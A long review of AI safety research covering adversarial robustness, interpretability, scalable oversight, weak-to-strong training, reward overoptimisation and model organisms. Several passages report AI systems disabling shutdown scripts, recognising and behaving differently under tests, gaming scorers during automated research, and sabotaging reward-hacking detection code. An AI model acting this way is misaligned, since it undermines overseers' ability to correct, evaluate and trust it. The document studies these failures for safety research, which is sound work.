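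Suppose 10% of the training recordings are noisy, but 50% of the recordings the system handles in use will be. Each noisy training recording then counts five times and each clear one about 0.56 times. If the system gets 20% of noisy recordings and 2% of clear ones wrong, its error rate is 3.8% on the original mixture and 11% on the weighted one. The weighted rate is a much better forecast of how the system will perform in use.

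The method assumes that the correct answer for a given recording stays the same, and developers can't check this without labelled examples from real use. It also fails when an important kind of input, such as noisy speech, is missing from the training data, because the weight would be infinite and there would be no recordings to apply it to.

A simpler option on the list was to train on many kinds of data and hope that the system would also cope with new ones. One of the paper's authors had found that this worked for speech recognition. Developers now do this on an enormous scale when they pretrain language models, and the Qwen Team did the same with the command formats of different coding tools. This training leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar, but the system may still fail to notice when an input is unfamiliar.

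### Accidents that the list left out

The 2016 list was about mistakes in a system's objective or training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the list's five problems with real cases and found that people and institutions had played a large part in the failures.

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. This looks like a case of unsafe exploration, since Uber was using public roads to collect data and improve its software. But Uber had expected failures and put a human operator in the car to deal with them, and the operator was looking at a phone.

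As a second safeguard, Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, pointed to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

A Tesla had crashed in Florida two years earlier, killing its driver, after Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Control researchers had studied the ability to interrupt a system as a technical problem, and this driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time. But the driver relied too much on the automation and did not react. The investigators found that monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel was a poor way to make sure the driver was paying attention.

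The third case was Watson, a cancer adviser that IBM built for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, and it adapted badly to new discoveries. When doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines because of a new drug, the evidence included only four patients with lung cancer, far too few to change Watson's predictions. The project ended without any doctor trusting Watson with actual patients.

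Raji and Dobbe also objected to the assumption that harm is accidental. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and some customers sued over their privacy. The company stood to gain from the release, which put its customers at risk. Better methods for getting a system to do what its designers want would not help people whose interests conflict with the designers'.

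Three chosen cases can't show how often accidents happen for these reasons. Both crashes also involved a technical failure, and a car that had recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive operator. But the human part is still a problem for AI researchers, because Uber's and Tesla's safeguards depended on people behaving in a way they often don't, and no gridworld experiment could have revealed that.

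The same issue comes up with coding agents. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests, so a safeguard that depends on their approval needs testing with busy people. Dobbe (2025) took up the argument again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the *International AI Safety Report*. If the criticism is right, control research needs a second connection to practice, in which investigators of real accidents help decide what researchers study.

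### Adversarial examples, a problem that resisted thousands of papers

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini used an adversarial example in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat. After a change that people can hardly notice, the network labels the photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence.

This looked like an ideal research problem. Anyone can tell a cat from guacamole, and researchers could define success exactly. Take an image *x*, its correct label *y* and a model *f*. The model is robust on that image if

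*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε

A common choice of ε is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images on which it meets this condition. In practice, researchers run a standard set of attacks and count the images on which none succeeds, so weak attacks can make the result too high.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness were uploaded from 2018 to 2023. It also describes models that scored about 80–90% in one standard test although attackers could break them completely, which shows how misleading the measurements can be.

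Carlini, a security researcher who has spent years checking defences against adversarial attacks, described one from a leading computer security conference. The model classified about 92% of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 5% when Carlini made a tiny correction to the paper's test. In 2020, progress on the main benchmark seemed steady enough to suggest about 90% accuracy under attack within a few years, but it then levelled off.

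*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. It covered 186 robust models, 98 of which were tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, against attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8. The most robust of these 98 was right 93.6% of the time on unaltered photographs and 75.28% of the time under attack, while the best ordinary model was right 99.5% of the time on unaltered photographs. A developer who switched to the robust model would therefore get about 13 times as many mistakes in normal use, and the model would still fail on about a quarter of the images under attack.

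Part of that difference comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average drop in accuracy on this benchmark was 7.6 percentage points. That is still a lot of accuracy to lose for protection against a threat that a developer may never have encountered. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the robust models averaged 73% accuracy on ordinary images and 47% under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much.

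Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the move to language models has made things worse. The image problem had a correct answer and a limit on how much an attacker could change, whereas a harmful answer has no exact definition and a user can type anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that judge can be wrong. A defence that works like the judge may also score well because the two make the same mistakes.

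Developers also update their models without announcing every change, so another researcher may not be able to repeat a result. And people still find failures that automated tests miss. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but didn't think anyone could do that for a language model. He also coauthored the paper by Rando and colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Bunzel's figures do independently support their pessimism about images.

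Some ideas carried over to language models. Developers train the models on known attacks and use separate classifiers to catch bad requests or answers. Old mistakes carried over too. Researchers had tried to detect adversarial images from a network's internal activity, but later attacks defeated those detectors, and similar methods for language models have run into similar trouble. The most useful practice to carry over may be asking people to attack a defence in ways its inventors did not plan for.

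Slower progress may be a hopeful sign that researchers have finally started working on real security, since defending against small changes to pixels was always a stand-in for it. Language models may also have an easier task in one respect. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, whereas a chatbot could just never give instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues replied that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to check that a model never reveals it.

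They accepted that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but thought the worst case had barely improved. For scientific work, they recommended smaller, precisely defined problems. This advice is slightly odd, because a decade of work on such a problem had brought slow progress. They argued that failure on a well-defined problem is at least visible, and that researchers who can't solve the simple version have little hope of solving the vague one.

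Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that require solving adversarial examples. This advice may be hard to follow, because a reward model can make similar errors and reinforcement learning tends to find them. The 2016 list already included such errors as a possible cause of reward hacking.

### Interpretability changes course

Many interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, so that people could read a model's reasoning and check it for deception. By 2024 much of their effort had gone into sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand.

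At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. A single number usually doesn't stand for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is a direction the autoencoder has learned, *f* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, and *f* is zero for almost all of them on any given token. Training minimises the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty for each entry in use. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to work out what it represents, such as questions or a particular city.

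Researchers had no list of the "true" concepts in a model to check autoencoders against, so they mostly judged them by how little error they made with a given number of active entries. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help with a more practical task, detecting that a user wanted to do something harmful. Their training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included difficult cases, such as harmless requests for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt.

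The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is high. Even on the unfamiliar prompts, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9% of the time.

A classifier that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant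 information.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks instead of signs of harm. Smith and colleagues fixed this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler tools.

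One experiment on one task can't settle whether a method is useful, and in hindsight the DeepMind team wasn't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. A group at Anthropic found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods in difficult conditions, and tests of other uses had also been disappointing. The DeepMind team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they win, so it decided to give them a lower priority.

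In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team would stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering and instead choose problems that seemed important for making highly capable AI safe. For each problem, it would find a proxy task, one it could already measure and where success was meant to show progress on the larger goal. The team had been disappointed with the ambitious approach, and newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly.

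In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says the team he leads learned little about autoencoders in the first half of 2024 and made progress once it asked what they were good for. The team thought it would have learned much faster if it had asked this from the beginning. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a small reduction in error would let anyone do. Autoencoders turned out to be good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

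The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model had a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model was running. The measured misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

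Google DeepMind took this to show that researchers could do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. Autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts, despite years of investment in them. The 8% is hard to interpret because changing a model's activations might cause some of the bad behaviour it seems to uncover. The team called this a core difficulty with such experiments.

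Its rule is therefore to try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

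### Objections to the pragmatic turn

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody can predict how people will use them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Ngo feared that much of the safety field had settled for small reductions in risk, and that new researchers might not even learn that they could aim for a deep understanding of intelligence.

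Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that not everyone thinks people need to understand intelligence from first principles to survive. One commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI research that created the danger. Ngo answered that deep learning had advanced by putting off understanding cognition and pursuing results that were easier to measure.

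The DeepMind team accepted that Ngo's kind of argument might be right, but its members disagreed about how much weight to give it. They wanted some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but thought too many already did, because researchers enjoy that work most. Their compromise was to explore freely for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that could show whether an insight was real.

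Newton and Darwin are not a fair sample, since people rarely remember the curious scientists whose work led nowhere. But two weeks is very short for a new theory. The rule would probably have stopped some good projects along with the bad ones, and missed discoveries are hard to count.

Optimising the proxy is a separate danger. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, warns that the harder researchers work on a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. The DeepMind team had itself given the example of a lie detector that could do perfectly on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss every model that lies without announcing it. The team's answer was to keep looking for ways in which the proxy and the goal could differ, and to change the proxy when they did. This is good advice, though it brings back some of the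 reliance on judgement that proxy tasks were supposed to reduce.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that interpretability research will often lose to simpler methods if it is judged only by whether it improves a safety measurement, because looking inside a model takes extra work. Researchers might then abandon work that taught them something. The essay also criticises a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers acknowledged that the description can include things the activations don't contain. A monitoring tool built on this method could therefore report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't.

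Proxy tasks can also test whether researchers understand a model's behavior. A researcher who claims to know why a model behaves in a certain way can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the behavior, then try the change. If the prediction fails, the explanation was probably wrong.

There isn't much evidence yet on whether the turn has produced better research. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working this way, so more than one team favors the approach. But the best examples, from Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, came before the announcement. They are good reasons to try the approach, but showing that it works better than the old one will require results from projects started under the new rules.

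### Why some problems led somewhere

Developers adopted solutions mainly when a failure was already causing them problems. OpenAI's customers were paying for a model that didn't follow instructions, and reward hacking can ruin an expensive training run. Adversarial images caused few such problems. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of them, but one remark was that the threat "looks futuristic". Side effects were also rarely a practical problem in 2017, when few general-purpose agents could damage anything outside a game.

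What became of a problem also depended on whether a partial solution was worth having. If people prefer a new chatbot's answers 85% of the time, the developer has a much better product, even though the other answers are no better than before. A partial defense against attacks, however, can still be easy to beat. If a classifier resists attack on 75.28% of images and an attacker can choose from ten random images, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7528¹⁰, or about 94%. Years of work on robustness could therefore produce a much higher score without making a system safe to rely on.

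The methods that lasted also depended less on the details of the systems where researchers first tried them. RLHF needs outputs that people can compare, so researchers could apply it to simulated robots, then to summaries, and then to chatbots. A penalty for side effects needs a description of the environment and a way to measure changes to it, which are manageable to provide in a gridworld but very hard to provide on the internet. Christiano's advice to study existing systems was therefore incomplete, because researchers also have to ask which parts of those systems will carry over to later ones.

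Robust accuracy and autoencoder error are both precise measures, and researchers spent years improving them, but their precision helped less than one might expect. Robust accuracy measured a real weakness, though not one that most developers needed to fix. It wasn't clear that a better autoencoder error would help anyone do anything. Customers did care about human preferences, even though these are much messier to measure.

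These conditions favour problems where an average improvement is useful and people can see the failures. The control problems that worry Soares have neither feature. A company can sell a coding assistant that behaves well almost all the time, but a system that could seize control would have to behave well every time it had the chance. Carlini argued that studying attackers helps even someone who worries only about accidents, because if a determined attacker can't make a model fail, it won't fail by accident either. By that standard, researchers have not yet made even image classifiers reliable.

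## Experiments on current models arranged to resemble future ones

Soares worries about failures in systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and researchers can't learn much about such failures from today's customers. Some researchers therefore run stand-in experiments, which use current models to recreate a situation they expect with later ones. They usually recreate a relation, such as a supervisor who knows less than the system they supervise. A researcher can arrange this today for one subject and hold back the right answers to check the result.

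Using a current model as a stand-in for a future one is similar to testing a small copy of a wing in a wind tunnel. Engineers can trust the wind tunnel test because they know from physics which quantities have to match between the copy and the aircraft. Control researchers have no such theory, so they have to judge how much the differences between the two models matter.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on models that already had more knowledge than some of their users. Her example was GPT-3, which had learned from a great deal of medical research but tended to answer health questions like a random person on the internet. She wanted to find out how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

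Her test, called sandwiching, uses a model that knows more about a task than non-experts do but less than experts do. The non-experts try to make the model perform well without help from the experts, who check the result at the end. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could.

Cotra's main reason was that people should practise what they will eventually need to be good at. She expected success to depend on many small details, such as whom to hire as judges, how to train them and how to combine their answers. She also hoped researchers would see mild versions of serious failures while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

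She also thought such projects would help the field. Funders and other scientists would find them easier to judge than theoretical work, and good results on large models would impress machine learning researchers who had no particular interest in long-term risk. Engineers without a gift for theory would be able to contribute too, and every new model would give them more tasks to work on.

One objection was that companies would do this work anyway because they want useful models. Cotra replied that a company would hire the best judges it could find and choose tasks where it could easily succeed, while sandwiching deliberately does neither. She said less about deceptive alignment and acknowledged that her projects did not directly target it.

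Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people multiple-choice questions from specialised exams, and questions about short stories of about 5,000 words with a five-minute limit. People could chat with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that often made mistakes. The researchers measured the share of questions people got right.

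| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimated expert level | 90.0% | 93.5% |

An average person working with the model closed about 40% of the gap between the model alone and the experts on the exam questions, and 37% on the reading questions. Participants did this by learning to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic, and some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the reading questions, participants asked it for quotations they could look up in the story.

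The results for confidence were less encouraging. On the exam questions, people's average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, higher than their accuracy. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Some participants believed plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. An overseer who is certain of a wrong answer will approve it instead of asking for help.

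The experiment was also easier than the situation it stood for. Bowman and colleagues showed the correct answer after each question, which let participants learn which strategies worked. Nobody could provide correct answers to someone overseeing a system that knows more than every expert. The participants also couldn't retrain the model, although Cotra's proposal included retraining. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person outperformed the model when working alone. The exclusions ensured that the remaining participants did worse than the model on their own, as the design requires, but also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

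### Weak teachers and strong students

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. The OpenAI team first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and the team trained a much larger model on those labels. The team also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

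The team measured how much of the difference between the two models the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5, of the gap. A student that reaches 84% has recovered 0.8 of the gap, but it still makes 16 mistakes in every hundred answers, compared with 10 if it had trained on correct answers. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

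A student can do better than the teacher whose labels it learns from. The team's explanation was that a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks from pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do, and a few wrong ones may not matter much.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the difference in size between student and teacher was greatest, students typically recovered about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. This helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. They could check that because they had the correct answers, which overseers of a superhuman system would not have.

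On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, gave better results. This is an old idea for controlling very capable AI. It improved the chess results, but helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

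Results were worst for reward modeling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task used the comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. It was the task closest to how developers train AI, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. An extra round of training on the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the recovered share by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

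The trend matters more for Christiano's scalability condition than any single score does. As the student grew, the recovered share rose on language tasks but fell on chess. The results could therefore support either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast, and the researchers could not explain why the tasks differed so much.

They identified two ways in which the experiment might be too easy. One is that a large model has little practice at imitating a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller students did. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. It could then learn to give the answer the supervisor expects even when it knows a better one. This is close to the gap in supervision that Christiano was researching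 when he debated Alfour.

The other difference is that people had already written about many of the tasks in the pretraining text, so the student may have seen good answers before. Nobody will have written down superhuman answers for a future model to read. To test whether this mattered, the team used an old image classifier to teach a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The student still did clearly better than its teacher, so earlier exposure to the answers can't fully explain the improvement.

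Other researchers soon built on the design, as Cotra and Christiano had hoped. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three training steps and the same formula. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the design to reward models that must predict preferences different from those in training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies the design theoretically. It proves limits on how well the student can do and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and to what the training rewards. It also warns against training the student for too long, because the student will start to learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen before the student had finished its first pass through the data.

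### Trials in production training

Whether these methods work in the training of a real product is a harder test, and Anthropic has tried it several times. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method has a pretrained model label a set of examples itself, and searches for the labels that fit together best. It gives each set of labels the score

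*U* = α*P* − *I*

Here *P* is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, and *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled correct. α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time.

Models trained on these labels did about as well on tests of mathematics and common misconceptions as models trained on correct labels. The method was also tested on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which models are much better than humans. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work on data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

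They also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined a reader who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can bring out a concept the model already has, but it can't reveal what a particular person wants. Christiano had raised a similar doubt about whether unsupervised learning would find the right version of a concept like "good".

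For the production trial, the team used the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on the human labels Anthropic used for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This is strong evidence that the method can work at full scale, although another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, and people can still evaluate most of what such an assistant does.

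In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem from Burns and colleagues to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000.

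Some of that improvement may have come from fitting the test. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some chose lucky random settings or found ways to avoid the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found. They also tried the best method on new kinds of data, where it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Another method worked in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

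The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap between two small models, so the team may never have tried the 0.97 method in production. The researchers suspected that their way of eliciting the larger model's knowledge was too crude. They also thought the agents' ideas tended to exploit features specific to the models and data the agents had worked with.

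In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used another way to imitate a weaker overseer supervising a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. A simulated audit measured the results across ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

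This is close to a real production task, but the two models scored only two points apart, at 156 and 158, on the capability index the researchers used. People may one day have to supervise systems that are further ahead of them than that. Sonnet 5 also chose among its attempts by their scores on the same kind of audit, so its result probably looks better than it would on a fresh test. The researchers did not check whether the good behaviour would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

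The same study has better evidence about transfer from smaller to larger models. In separate experiments, agents running Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct the ten faults in small open-weight models. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Methods tuned on a single test did not generalise this way, which suggests that using several different stand-ins at once can reduce the gap between a stand-in and its target.

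### What happens when a system trains too hard against its judge

Many of these experiments rely on an automatic judge, and a system can learn to score well with the judge without getting better. Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human judges would have been very expensive, because the researchers needed to know the true quality of the system's answers throughout training. They therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of the humans and trained other reward models on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised a system against one of these imperfect copies and tracked the gold score.

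They compared two ways of optimising. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves it alone, but has it write *n* answers and keeps the one the reward model likes most. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original system's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the RLHF penalty. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

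best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The α part is the improvement the system would make if its early progress continued, and the β part is what it loses by exploiting the reward model's errors. Here is the reinforcement learning curve with the made-up values α = 1.5 and β = 0.5:

| KL divergence | *d* | Gain, α*d* | Loss, β*d* log *d* | True score |
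|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 144 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 0.0 |

The true score peaks where the slope of its curve, α − β − β log *d*, is zero. This happens at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), or 7.4 in this example. At about 2.7 times that distance, the score is back to its starting value. With best-of-*n*, the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance.

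The true score rises at first because the reward model scores ordinary answers mostly accurately, so an answer with a higher reward is usually better. As training continues, the easy improvements run out and the system produces more answers that the reward model overrates. If these errors were unrelated to quality, the true score would only level off. It falls because the features that earn undeserved reward often make an answer worse, as with ChatGPT's wordiness.

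The experiments also tested the penalty that developers use to keep a system close to its starting point. With the penalty, the system got a higher score from the imperfect reward model at a given distance from that point, but its gold score did not measurably improve. In this setting, stopping training earlier would apparently have worked as well. Larger systems gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance and they over-optimised by about the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, since one might have expected a more capable system to exploit the same reward model much more.

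*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The curves are less useful for deciding how many human judgements to collect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clear law for its effect.

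A gold reward model judges more consistently than a person, who can get tired or change their mind, and a system that trains only against a copy of it has no opportunity to persuade it. The experiments therefore leave out the manipulation that Christiano worried about with the reward button. Developers also can't see the gold curve for a real product, so they have to keep asking people whether the latest version is better. But the basic result has held up across different methods and judges, and it is a reason for caution when training against a reward model, which developers do every day.

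### Models with deliberate faults

Another approach is to deliberately give a model the fault that researchers are worried about, so that they can study it. Such a model is called a model organism. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued that researchers had too few examples of the failures they feared most, such as deceptive alignment, and should try to produce them in the laboratory. Researchers could then vary the training to see what makes a fault more likely, and test whether a remedy removes it. A convincing example might also settle disagreements about whether the danger is real.

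Anthropic researchers used this approach in early 2025 to test whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model on documents describing about fifty supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors. The model also exploited some errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

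Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model and using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Auditors outside AI companies often have only that kind of access.

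The researchers who planted the hidden objective in this exercise knew what it was, which is rare in this field. But the exercise can't show how well the same methods would work on an objective that nobody planted. The researchers had taught this one through documents, so a team that searched the training data could find evidence of it. An objective that developed by accident might leave no such evidence, and real auditors wouldn't know whether a hidden objective existed.

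*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, came closer to the real situation. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early with a signal that means success, so that every test appears to pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where cheating was possible.

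The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with RLHF made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

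Three remedies helped: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model cheated on nearly every task, but other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because a model that cheats against its instructions also learns that it is the kind of system that does forbidden things, and it doesn't learn this when cheating is allowed. Anthropic reported that it had started using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

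This is the shortest path in this area from a stand-in experiment to a product. It also suggests that the kind of cheating the Qwen Team found may, under some conditions, affect how a model behaves elsewhere as well as spoil the training run. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the information about cheating and picked tasks that were easy to cheat on. The experiment shows that real training tasks can produce this result, but it doesn't estimate how often they do when developers are trying to prevent it.

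### The comparison with ape language

Some researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, thought parts of this work had gone badly wrong. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

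Those attempts had seemed very successful. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". But the researchers had become attached to their animals and mostly recorded the most impressive moments. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did. He found that the trainers were giving Nim cues without realising it, and that Nim's longest sentence was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. The evidence fitted the duller explanation that the apes made signs more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Funding for the research soon collapsed.

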